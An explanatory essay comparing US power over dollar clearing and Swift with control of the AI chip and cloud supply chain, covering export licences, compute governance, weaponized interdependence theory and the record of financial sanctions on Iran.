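# Weaponized interdependence: what financial chokepoints teach about controlling AI compute

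## Payment systems, AI chips and the governments that control them

Weaponized interdependence is a state's use of its authority over the hubs of an international network to spy on or coerce others who depend on that network. A hub is a point through which so much traffic or supply passes that others cannot easily go around it. The political scientists Farrell and Newman named the practice in 2019, and one of their two main cases was the network that carries messages between banks. The United States has used the dollar this way for about two decades, against Iran and Russia among others. Since 2022 it has also restricted exports of advanced AI chips, mainly to China. Those chips, with the data centres that house them, supply compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. The record of what happens when a government closes a hub to someone is much longer for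 finance than for compute, but whether the lessons from payments hold for compute depends a good deal on how the two systems work.

### How a dollar payment travels

Suppose a mining company in Peru agrees to pay a manufacturer in Malaysia US$1 million for pumps. The buyer's bank in Lima and the seller's bank in Kuala Lumpur probably hold no accounts with each other, so they can't settle the payment directly. But each has a dollar account at a bank in New York. These New York banks are called correspondents. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Correspondent Banking and “De-Risking” Issues* (2022) defines correspondent banking as formal agreements between banks to provide payment services for each other.

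The Lima bank takes $1 million from the buyer's account and sends an instruction to its New York correspondent. The correspondent takes the same sum from the Lima bank's account and pays it to the New York correspondent of the Malaysian bank. This second New York bank adds $1 million to the Malaysian bank's account, and the Malaysian bank credits the manufacturer. The dollars move between ledgers in New York, with only messages sent overseas. The law firm Mayer Brown (2021) describes the same route and calls New York a hub for correspondent accounts.

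Payment instructions and the money itself move through separate systems, which accounts of sanctions often run together. The instructions normally travel over Swift (also written SWIFT), a messaging network that banks founded in 1973 to replace the telex and that now connects more than 11,500 institutions in over 200 countries and territories. Swift does not hold or move the money.

The main private system for settling large dollar payments is CHIPS, owned by the bank-owned company The Clearing House; the Federal Reserve runs a public one, Fedwire. CHIPS handled an average of $2.014 trillion a day in 2025, Payments Dive reported. Only 43 banks take part directly, according to The Clearing House's *CHIPS* page, and every other bank has to go through one of them to use it. CHIPS offsets payments against each other. If one bank owes another $10 million and is owed $9 million in return, only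 $1 million needs to change hands. Across the network, each dollar of funding supports about $26 of payments. More payments cancel out in a larger pool, so banks have a reason to settle where other banks do. This helps explain why the hub is hard to move.

The dollar's large share of payments adds to this. Swift's *Global Currency Tracker* (2026) puts the dollar at 50.73 per cent of the value of payments on the network in May 2026, or 59.10 per cent excluding payments within the eurozone. The euro came second on the latter measure, at 13.92 per cent. The tracker covers only what banks send over Swift, so it is a good indication of how widely the dollar is used, but not a complete count.

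### Who can stop the payment

The US Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control, can stop payments at settlement. It publishes lists of people, companies and banks that Americans may not deal with, and US banks must block or reject payments involving them. If the Malaysian manufacturer were on such a list, the payment would stop in New York, even though neither the buyer nor the seller was American.

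The office also penalises foreign companies afterwards. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Abely and Anderson, 2026) describes an Indian manufacturer that shipped tobacco to North Korea. The goods never came near the United States, and the customer paid through intermediaries that were also abroad, but the payment was in dollars. On that ground alone, the manufacturer had to pay $332,500 to settle. Lawyers call this currency-based jurisdiction. Abely and Anderson examined the 127 enforcement actions the office made public between January 2017 and January 2025. Only 26, about 20 per cent, relied wholly or partly on the dollar link, but they produced 60 per cent of the roughly $3.16 billion in penalties and settlements.

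The legal basis for this power is weaker than these sums suggest. The law professor William Dodge, whose work Abely and Anderson discuss, argues that clearing a payment that begins and ends abroad has too little effect inside the United States to justify regulating it under international law. He also doubts that Congress has authorised the president to go beyond that law. The US government disagrees and treats the passage of money through a US bank as an ordinary domestic connection. But none of the office's fifteen enforcement actions between President Trump's return to office in January 2025 and 15 May 2026 relied on the dollar alone. This is probably a change of policy rather than a loss of power, since New York banks must still screen the payments that pass through them.

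The Treasury has no such direct control over Swift's messages. Swift is a cooperative under Belgian law, with some 2,400 shareholding institutions. The G-10 central banks oversee it, with the National Bank of Belgium in the lead and the Federal Reserve as one member. Swift states that it has no authority to decide on sanctions and must follow EU regulations. It disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, and Russian banks in 2022 and 2025, because EU regulations required it to. The Banque de France's *SWIFT, a key player at the heart of financial transactions* likewise describes the company as unable to adopt sanctions against its clients.

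In November 2018, the month renewed US sanctions on Iran took full effect, Swift suspended certain Iranian banks. It cites no EU regulation for this step, only the stability and integrity of the wider financial system. Farrell and Newman treat financial messaging as a hub that the United States controls together with its allies, and expect that control to work as long as those governments agree.

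A bank cut off from Swift can still send payment instructions by other means, though more slowly and at greater cost. Losing its correspondent accounts is worse, because the bank then has no dollars to transfer.

### From chip design to AI model

Compute reaches its users through a longer chain, which begins with goods and ends with services. Nvidia, in California, designs the leading AI chips but has no factories, so TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them by building up circuits in layers on silicon wafers. For the finest layers, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern with light of very short wavelength. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. High-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips, sits right beside the processor, which reduces delays in getting data to it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States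 supply all of this memory. TSMC then joins the processor and memory into one working unit, a step called advanced packaging.

Companies such as Microsoft and Amazon then install the finished chips, often by the tens of thousands, in data centres with their own power supply, cooling and networking. Cloud customers rent time on the chips over the internet. An AI developer, for example, may rent them to train a model, adjusting the model's numerical weights until it performs well. The same kind of chip then runs the model for the public. A hospital in Lima that queries the model depends on every link in this chain without handling any chips itself.

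Most links have very few suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the links on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each supplier's market share, adds the squares and multiplies by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. TSMC's 90 per cent share of advanced packaging alone contributes 0.9² × 10,000 = 8,100. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174 and cloud services only 1,410, so the concentration is mostly in chip production. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) provides a newer figure for contract chipmaking, and Epoch AI tracks who owns the chips after they are sold.

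| Step | Main suppliers or owners | Share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips (accelerators) | Nvidia | about 86% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Contract chipmaking, all chips | TSMC | 72.5% of revenue | April–June 2026 | TrendForce |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 100% together; largest about 57% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
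| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Cloud services | three largest providers | 63% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Ownership of AI compute | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% | October–December 2025 | Epoch AI |

The TSMC revenue figure covers all contract chips, not only those for AI. A widely cited higher figure, that Taiwan makes 92 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, comes from research published in 2021 and should be used with care.

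Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together owned or rented the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s (the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of comparison) at the end of 2025, out of some 16 million in operation worldwide. Control is more concentrated by country. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), and almost every other state obtains such AI through foreign cloud services and programming interfaces.

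Chip production is also more spread out than dollar clearing, which relies on accounts held in one city under one government. The steps that produce a chip take place in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and the US government has direct authority over only some of them.

### Export licences

The United States influences the chip supply chain mainly through export licences. A licence permits an exporter to send a given item to a given recipient, usually for a stated use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which items need one. An exporter compares the chip with the bureau's control list, then checks the country of destination and the buyer. If the rules require a licence, the exporter applies, and the bureau consults other departments, including the Pentagon, before it approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions. Some rules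 also cover goods that foreign companies make abroad with US technology, so a US regulation can bind a factory in Taiwan.

The list sets measurable thresholds for chips, based mainly on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs roughly 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. Multiplying by length makes chips that use different number formats roughly comparable because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, doubling the length of the numbers usually halves a chip's peak speed.

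*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that rules centred on compute persist because they suit what agencies can already do, which is write thresholds, license shipments and audit facilities. On this view, the rules replace the disputed question of which uses of AI amount to weapons with one that officials can settle by counting. This objection is stronger against using compute as a measure of danger than against using it as a bottleneck, because a developer who cannot get enough chips cannot train the largest models, whatever their purpose.

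### Why compute looks governable

Compute governance means using control over computing hardware to observe, steer or restrict how AI is developed and used. Tim Hwang drew attention to the possibility in 2018, but Sastry, Heim and colleagues gave the idea its standard form in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They compare compute with the other ingredients of AI, mainly data and algorithms, and find four properties that make compute easier to control.

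Compute is detectable, because training an advanced model takes thousands of chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the relevant size existed in 2023. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users can't occupy it at once. A published algorithm is harder to control because anyone can easily copy it, and they note that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications. It also comes from few suppliers, so a government has few companies to supervise.

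From these properties they derive three things a government could do: see who is building what, influence who gets compute, and enforce rules by withholding it. The first and last closely match what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, the power to gather information from what passes through a hub, and the chokepoint effect, the power to limit or deny others' access to the hub.

Much of the factual basis has held up. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, still finds that chip production is extremely concentrated and that most AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. Barnett also identifies limits to the control this gives governments. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a handful, so hardware controls restrict training far more than use. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed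 for a given level of ability, by between threefold and sixtyfold a year in the estimates Barnett collects. If a model takes 90,000 chips to train today, an equally capable one would take 10,000 in two years at the low estimate and 25 at the high one. A government could still find and supervise a cluster of 10,000 chips, but 25 would fit in an ordinary office building.

By contrast, the Peruvian company's payment will still require a million dollars in New York, however much its bank's methods improve. The bank will also need access to New York again next month, whereas a data centre that already has its chips can keep running them without another export licence. A cloud customer is more like the bank, because the provider can close the account at any time. The comparison with finance may therefore hold for rented compute but fail for chips that a buyer already owns.

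## What weaponized interdependence means and when it works

Farrell and Newman explain how banks unintentionally gave some governments power over others by building Swift and setting up correspondent accounts in New York. Their argument starts with how networks grow.

### How a network acquires a hub

A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them, such as accounts or messaging links. A node's degree is the number of ties it has. New nodes tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, which network researchers call preferential attachment. In the standard model, the chance that a new node connects to a given existing node equals the existing node's degree divided by the sum of all existing nodes' degrees.

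Suppose ten small banks each have a tie to one large bank and none to each other. The large bank has 10 ties and each small bank has 1, so the counts sum to 20. If the next bank picks a partner in proportion to each bank's ties, it picks the large bank with probability 10/20, or one half, and any particular small bank with probability 1/20. The large bank's lead will therefore probably grow.

Farrell and Newman also give economic reasons for this pattern, mainly that a service becomes more useful to each member as others join. Swift grew this way. In the 1970s First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, was promoting its own messaging system, and other banks worried about depending on it. A group of European and American banks built Swift instead. When Swift sent its first message in 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. Twenty years later the European Commission found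 that Swift held a monopoly and had to admit institutions it had turned away, so even more institutions came to rely on it. By 2016 the banks all depended on Swift, which carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year.

Suppose 100 banks all want to exchange payment messages. Linking every pair directly takes 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 links, while connecting every bank to one hub takes only 100. But the hub also leaves each bank more exposed. A bank with direct links can lose one and still reach 98 others, so a government that wanted to isolate it would have to persuade or compel all 99 other banks. If the banks rely on a hub, closing one link cuts a bank off from all 99, although in practice slower channels remain. Whoever runs the hub can also see the traffic between all 4,950 pairs, whereas a bank with direct links sees only the 99 pairs it belongs to, or 2 per cent.

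The same arithmetic shows why a hub is hard to replace. If ten banks set up a rival, each can reach nine others through it, compared with 99 through the old one. They could stay connected to both, but then the rival is only a backup. To replace the old hub, they would have to get many other banks to move at about the same time.

Governments let their banks depend on a system that another state could close to them. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, suggests that they were less wary because companies and nonprofits, rather than states, built most of these networks. The United States was also slow to recognize the power it had. Treasury officials at first resisted financial sanctions as counterproductive and were later surprised by how strong these tools were. If Drezner is right, a new hub of this kind may be harder to build now, because governments know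 how another state could use it.

### Authority and institutions

A state can use a hub against others only if it has legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can exercise that authority. Farrell and Newman expect a state that meets both conditions to benefit from both the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. If several states share authority over the hubs, they have to act together to use them this way.

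The EU has authority over Swift, but its institutions for using finance in this way are fragmented, and it has no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office. In Farrell and Newman's account, the EU has controlled Swift only when its member states agreed unanimously on sanctions under pressure from the United States.

The United States has the institutions to use chokepoints but sometimes lacks authority over them. In *Weaponized Interdependence, U.S. Economic Statecraft, and Chinese Grand Strategy*, Ford (2024) recalls searching the chip supply chain with other State Department officials for chokepoints to use against China. American companies had a near monopoly on the software for designing advanced chips, so in 2020 the government restricted China's access to it through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with US technology. To restrict access to ASML's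 lithography machines, the officials had to begin persuading the Dutch government.

### The Treasury and Swift's messages

The panopticon effect can operate without the chokepoint effect, as it did when the Treasury began reading Swift's messages. Governments had seen the value of these records well before 2001. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked Swift for access. Swift refused, saying that it only carried messages, like a telephone company, and that investigators should ask the banks.

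After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Treasury stopped asking Swift for data and began ordering it to hand data over. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) recounts that, until the end of 2009, Swift kept all the relevant messages on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in the United States. The Treasury served administrative subpoenas on the American site under its Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, and Swift had to comply, according to its own *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*. A US subpoena could reach a message between two foreign banks because a copy was kept in Virginia.

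The *New York Times* revealed the secret programme in June 2006. Europeans concerned about civil liberties objected, and in June 2007 the Treasury sent the EU a list of safeguards for handling the data. The Council of the European Union, in *Processing and protection of personal data subpoenaed by the Treasury Department* (2007), took note of these safeguards but called them unilateral. The Treasury could still collect the data without anyone's consent.

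That changed on 1 January 2010, when Swift split its system into an American zone and a European one. The Treasury could no longer count on finding a copy of European messages in the United States, so it needed an agreement with the EU to keep the programme going. The European Parliament rejected the first version. Senior US officials, including Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner, argued for the programme, and a revised agreement took effect on 1 August 2010.

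Under this agreement Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each US request before Swift hands over any data. Overseers appointed by Swift and the European Commission can then block individual searches. In the three years to November 2021, Treasury analysts ran 29,807 searches, according to the Commission's review. The overseers questioned 697 of these and blocked 114, about 0.4 per cent of all searches, because the search terms were too broad. Europol and EU member states made 508 requests of their own, and almost half of the leads from all searches went to Europol.

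It is hard to judge from this how much the data helped, because the Treasury supplied most of the examples of successful investigations and withholds details of how much data it receives. But the figures help explain why European governments kept the arrangement. Farrell and Newman conclude that the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved of the surveillance as long as the United States shared the results. Banks also stayed with Swift after 2006, though they might have left if they had had an alternative.

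Export licensing also gives the US government information. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that American exporters may supply only with a licence. Ford reports that the government sometimes added organisations largely to find out what they were buying, since most trade leaves no such record. This information is narrower than what Swift's servers provide, because a licence application describes a proposed sale and not what the buyer later does with the goods.

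### Watching the internet without closing it

Farrell and Newman compare Swift with the internet, where they think one of the conditions was only partly met. The United States did have the hubs. Some 300 undersea cables carry 97 per cent of internet traffic between continents, and a large part of the world's data passes through the servers of a few American companies. After 2001 the National Security Agency used this position to collect foreigners' data on a huge scale. The PRISM programme let the government compel technology companies to produce records. The government also copied traffic directly from the networks of carriers such as AT&T.

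Yet the United States did not shut other countries out of the internet. Farrell and Newman partly attribute this to its institutions. In the 1990s the Clinton administration decided that online business should mostly regulate itself, so the government later had few means of ordering technology companies to exclude anyone. They also note that successive administrations thought an open internet helped American companies and the spread of democracy.

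This second explanation makes the case less conclusive, because if Washington didn't want to close the internet to anyone, its never having done so reveals little about whether it could have. The American campaign against WikiLeaks, which published leaked government documents, also suggests that informal pressure can stand in for legal powers. Stuster (2021), in *The New Network Literature*, summarises Natasha Tusikov's account that under US pressure, payment companies stopped working with WikiLeaks, it lost its web domain, and Amazon disabled its cloud storage. Cutting off a country is a much larger step than cutting off one organisation. Still, a government can write a new law much faster than its rivals can build a new hub, so the lack of an institution gives those rivals little lasting protection.

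### Older ideas of economic power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman studied how trade gives a large country power over a small one. If the small country sells most of its exports to the large one, which could easily buy elsewhere, the large country can extract favours by threatening to stop buying. The small country can escape this by finding other trading partners. In an interview for Japan SPOTLIGHT, *Weaponized Interdependence* (2023), Farrell gives China's imports of Australian coal as an example of dependence between two countries. Losing them would cause China some unhappiness, but other countries also sell coal. Drezner argues that countries can escape a two-country relationship more easily than a network. A bank barred from dollar clearing gains little by turning to a different foreign bank, because that bank also gets its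 dollars through New York.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued in *Power and Interdependence* (1977) that when two states depend on each other unequally, the less dependent one can use the difference to bargain. They later accepted that the United States looked like a hub in many global networks, but expected other hubs to appear and the inequality to shrink. Farrell and Newman expect the inequality to last, because each newcomer has reason to join the hub that everyone else uses. Stuster thinks Farrell and Newman make Keohane and Nye's school sound more naive than it was. Keohane defined cooperation as states adjusting to one another through discord, which would cover most economic pressure short of war.

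Farrell and Newman acknowledge a debt to Susan Strange's concept of "structural power", the power to shape the frameworks within which states and companies deal with each other. A state can have this power without intending to use it, or even noticing it. Weaponized interdependence is narrower and easier to check, because an analyst can ask which nodes are central, which government has authority over them, and what its laws allow.

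Farrell and Newman write in *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion* that traditional trade sanctions denied a target access to a domestic market, whereas the newer kind denies it access to the networks that underlie the world economy.

### Coercion and denial

Coercion means threatening or inflicting harm to change what a target chooses to do. President Trump's "maximum pressure" sanctions on Iran were coercive because they were meant to make Tehran limit its nuclear programme and its support for allied armed groups. Denial means withholding something so that the target is less able to act, whatever it chooses. American controls on chip exports to China began as denial. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the aim was to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

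Deterring an adversary and weakening it can require opposite policies. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, gives the example of a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. If the United States wants to deter an invasion by threatening to cut off technology, it should first let China become more dependent on American products. If it wants to make China less able to invade, it should cut off the technology now. It can't do both with the same chips, because once it has cut them off, it can no longer threaten to do so. Both approaches had supporters in the second Trump administration. Secretary of State Marco Rubio pressed for tighter controls to slow Chinese AI, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of getting China "addicted" to American chips.

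Coercion succeeds if the target changes its policy, which it has little reason to do unless it believes the pressure will then stop. Denial succeeds if the target achieves less than it would have otherwise. This is harder to measure, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed with unlimited American chips.

### Three tests of a chokepoint

Many dependencies only look like chokepoints. Fishman, who directs a centre on economic power at the Council on Foreign Relations, counts a dependency as a chokepoint only if one country or a group of close allies dominates the market, buyers have no short-term substitute, and using the position would hurt the target much more than the user.

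Fishman uses "dominance" to mean a near-monopoly, typically a share of around 90 per cent. The United States is the world's largest importer but takes only about 13 per cent of global imports, so a country it shut out completely could still sell to the other 87 per cent of the market. American tariffs sharply reduced Brazil's and China's exports to the United States in 2025, yet both countries set records for total exports that year.

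The dollar's share depends on what one counts, however. Fishman notes that the dollar is used in nearly 90 per cent of foreign exchange transactions, but each transaction involves two currencies, so all currencies' shares add up to 200 per cent. In payments sent over Swift, the dollar's share is only about half. The dollar is a chokepoint less because of its share than because dollar payments pass through New York.

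Medical masks failed as a chokepoint because the United States could find substitutes for China's supply. In January 2020 it bought about three-quarters of its masks from China, and when China curbed exports, American shops ran out. But masks are simple to make, and within a year US factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks.

Canada's case shows why the relative harm to each side matters. Canada looks very exposed because it sends more than 75 per cent of its exports to the United States and can't redirect its pipelines. But one economist estimated that a 25 per cent tariff on Canadian goods would cost Americans about $700 per household. The Trump administration exempted most Canadian imports, and by December 2025 the effective tariff rate was only 3.1 per cent.

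Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, are a very different case. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30 per cent of the American supply of one of these metals, neodymium, would cost the US economy more than $600 billion. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the US loss would be more than 17 times China's export earnings.

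Governments can misjudge how much an opponent would lose by using a chokepoint. Before the 2026 war with Iran, analysts assumed that Tehran would not close the Strait of Hormuz, because Iran ships its own oil through it. Iran instead struck a few ships with cheap drones and missiles, which scared off other countries' tankers while its own kept sailing.

Nvidia's share of AI chips, about 86 per cent, more or less meets the standard of dominance. Cloud services are more doubtful, because Fishman puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle at just over 70 per cent. These tests also need to be applied together with Farrell and Newman's conditions. TSMC has a dominant 90 per cent share of advanced packaging, but Taiwan's government has first authority over the factories.

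### Objections and replies

Drezner's essay introduces a volume edited by Drezner, Farrell and Newman (2020), and several of its contributors question how widely the theory applies. Emily Meierding, for example, finds that the United States would struggle to weaponize the energy market, even with partners. Mikhail Krutikhin finds that European customers diversified their supplies, which undermined Russia's attempts to use its gas exports for political ends.

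Farrell and Newman can reply that the oil market has many sellers and no single point of control, so their theory would not predict success there. Gas is harder for them to explain, since one state company controlled the Russian supply. Perhaps pipelines between a seller and particular buyers are closer to Hirschman's trade dependence than to a network with a hub. But if every success counts as weaponized interdependence and every failure as something else, no evidence could count against the theory. Farrell and Newman call their own two cases a "plausibility probe", which is weaker than a test.

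Other contributors show that a state can apply pressure without a dominant hub. Stuster reports that Florian Bodamer and Kaija Schilde examine joint fighter aircraft programmes, in which the partners depend on each other fairly equally. The United States still expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme, but replacing the Turkish parts makers was likely to cost more than $1.5 billion. Coercion may therefore not require an unequal network, but such a network makes it much cheaper for the coercing state. Harold James warns that overuse will drive others to build alternatives, which would limit how long the power lasts.

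Drezner also complains that commentators now call almost everything weaponized. Farrell and Newman agree, and want to reserve the term for pressure that works through networks. Ford would rather loosen it, and argues that weaponized interdependence is a matter of degree because networks vary in how centralised they are and governments vary in their ability to exploit them. This fits compute better than a strict definition does, because authority over the chip supply chain is divided among several governments. But a looser definition also makes the term easier to apply too widely, which is what Drezner fears.

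A state that controls a hub can still fail to make its targets give in. Drezner argues that controlling a hub makes coercion easier to attempt, because the state needs fewer allies and loses less itself, but leaves the conditions for success largely unchanged. By 2020 American financial sanctions had won no concessions from Iran or Venezuela, although the threat of penalties had worked against US allies in Europe. Bruce Jentleson similarly objects that Farrell and Newman focus too much on power and too little on whether using it achieves anything. The fairest reply is that their theory is about who can inflict harm, so a separate theory is needed to explain which targets will yield.

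In Drezner's account, a government that expects further conflict will resist conceding, because a concession now would weaken it in the next dispute. States are therefore most eager to sanction the adversaries least likely to comply. If the same holds for chips, American pressure should work better on the Netherlands than on China.

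## What financial exclusion did to Iran and Russia

The United States and its allies have shut Iran and Russia out of dollar payments and Swift more fully than any other large economy. This badly hurt both countries' economies. The pressure preceded a major concession only once, in Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement, and analysts still disagree about how much it contributed.

### Iran, 2012 to 2015

From 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, which can produce reactor fuel or, at higher concentrations, material for nuclear weapons. Iran lost most of its access to dollars well before it lost Swift. In November 2008 the US Treasury stopped American banks from clearing payments that foreign banks sent each other on Iran's behalf. Iran turned to other currencies, and in 2011 it was still exporting about 2.5 million barrels of crude oil a day.

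The campaign to remove Iranian banks from Swift began, according to Farrell and Newman, with United Against Nuclear Iran, a private group led by prominent American diplomats. In January 2012 the group wrote to Swift, accusing it of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. On 2 February the Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have let the US government sanction Swift. The EU acted in March, and Swift (2012) announced that it would disconnect the banks on 17 March, calling this an "extraordinary and unprecedented step". DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) reported that about 30 banks were affected.

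Several other measures took effect in the same year. The EU stopped buying Iranian oil and barred European insurers from covering the tankers that carried it. The United States threatened foreign banks that handled oil payments through Iran's central bank, but exempted countries that cut their purchases. Twenty countries obtained exemptions.

The economic cost to Iran was severe. Its crude exports fell to 1.5 million barrels a day in 2012 and 1.1 million in the first nine months of 2013, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Oil paid for nearly half of government spending. Inflation passed 50 per cent, the currency fell sharply, and the economy shrank by about 5 per cent in 2013.

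The political result was slower to appear, and an assessment in mid-2013 would have found that sanctions had failed. In May of that year, *Iran Sanctions*, a report for Congress (Katzman, 2013), judged that the economic harm had not yet compelled Iran's leaders to compromise, and that the strategic effect might even be fading as the country adjusted. Six months later, Iran signed an interim agreement to restrict its nuclear programme. A later edition of the report (Congressional Research Service, 2015) concluded that sanctions had "arguably contributed" to Iran's acceptance.

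The full agreement followed in July 2015. Iran accepted inspections and agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. In return, the other parties promised to lift their nuclear-related sanctions. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, had made lifting the Swift ban a priority in the talks, which is fairly good evidence that the ban hurt Iran.

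But the United States had also changed its demand. It had begun secret talks with Iran in Oman before Iranians elected the more conciliatory Hassan Rouhani as president in June 2013, and it came to accept some uranium enrichment, which the Security Council had told Iran to stop. Sanctions probably brought Iran to negotiate seriously, but there might have been no deal if the United States had still insisted on no enrichment at all.

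### Why foreign banks did not return

In January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had met its first commitments, the EU took many Iranian banks off its sanctions list and Swift reconnected them. Oil buyers returned quickly, but the large European banks mostly stayed away, so Iran found it much easier to sell oil than to finance a factory or an order of aircraft.

One reason was that the United States had lifted only some of its sanctions. It let foreign companies trade with Iran but kept its own embargo, including the ban on clearing Iranian payments in New York. A European bank with an Iranian customer therefore had to make sure none of the related payments went through the dollar system. It also had to check that the customer had no hidden owner in the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that runs many Iranian businesses and remained under sanctions. Bankers knew the penalty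 for a mistake could be large, because the French bank BNP Paribas had agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for violating US sanctions on Iran and other countries.

Lawyers call the result over-compliance, which means refusing lawful business because the risk of a penalty outweighs the profit. Suppose a bank expects to earn $10 million a year from Iranian customers but sees a 1 per cent chance each year of a $2 billion penalty. Its expected loss is 0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million, twice the profit, so it will refuse the business even if its lawyers are 99 per cent sure it is legal.

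In May 2016, US Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London to reassure them and encourage them to do legitimate business with Iran. Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer, replied in the *Wall Street Journal* that the bank had no intention of doing so. Levey had earlier run the Treasury's financial campaign against Iran, so he was well placed to judge how much protection official reassurance gave a bank.

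Banks also doubted that the relief would last. A lender who saw a 10 per cent chance each year of sanctions returning would give a ten-year project only about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of escaping them. In fact, the United States left the agreement in May 2018, less than 28 months after the relief began.

A government can lift a sanction, but it usually can't order a private bank to lend. This weakens coercion, because a target that expects little benefit from relief has less reason to make concessions to get it.

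### Iran since 2018

The Trump administration asked for much more than the 2015 agreement had delivered. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed twelve demands, including an end to all enrichment and the withdrawal of Iranian-commanded forces from Syria. The administration restored its sanctions in August and November 2018.

Buyers of Iranian oil began to leave before the law required it. EIA (2018) reported that exports of crude and condensate, a light oil that comes up with natural gas, fell by 30 per cent between June and September, although the energy sanctions only took effect in November. The later decline was even steeper, though its low point in 2020 coincided with the pandemic, when demand for oil collapsed worldwide. EPRINC's *Iranian Petroleum Exports Under Shifting U.S. Sanctions Regimes* attributes the recovery that followed to changing sanctions, lax enforcement and skilful evasion.

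| Period | Exports, million barrels a day | Products counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2.5 | crude | EIA |
| 2012 | 1.5 | crude | EIA |
| January–September 2013 | 1.1 | crude | EIA |
| June 2018 | 2.7 | crude and condensate | EIA |
| September 2018 | 1.9 | crude and condensate | EIA |
| Mid-2020 | 0.68 | petroleum | EPRINC |
| After the recovery | about 2.0 | petroleum | EPRINC |

This time the EU opposed the sanctions, but Swift suspended Iranian banks anyway in November 2018. Farrell and Newman attribute this to the threat of US sanctions, whatever Swift said publicly. They had expected the United States to struggle to use Swift against coordinated European opposition, so American power over the network may be greater than their theory implies.

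The political result was the opposite of what Washington had demanded. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019 and started enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021, much closer to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1972* (2025), talks to restore the agreement ran from April 2021 to August 2022 and failed. In August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom began the process of restoring UN sanctions. A month later the EU restored its own, including an asset freeze on Iran's central bank and a ban on buying Iranian crude. The EU had never lifted all its limits on financial messaging.

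By then, military force had made the effect of sanctions much harder to isolate. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended inspectors' access to them. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) dates the ceasefire to 8 April and a memorandum on ending the war to 18 June. The memorandum gave the two sides 60 days to negotiate over the nuclear programme and sanctions.

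On 22 June the Treasury issued a 60-day licence for Iranian oil sales. Iran had first made commitments on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and on nuclear inspections, according to Reuters' *US lifts Iran oil sanctions in first major step toward deal* (2026). Ya Libnan's *U.S. issues sweeping Iran oil sanctions waivers* (2026) reported that the licence allowed sales in dollars for the first time in more than four decades. Iran badly needed the money. Gnana's *US waiver throws Iran oil exports a lifeline after five-year low* (2026) found that exports were only starting to recover from their wartime collapse and that China was the only major customer.

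The difficulties of 2016 seemed likely to return. Shalal and Gardner (2026) warned in *Undoing the 'tangled nest' of Iran sanctions won't be easy or quick* that legal, political and commercial obstacles to removing the sanctions could take years to overcome. The licence lasted only 15 days. The United States revoked it on 7 July after attacks on three tankers in the strait (Gulf Times, *US revokes Iran oil waiver*, 2026).

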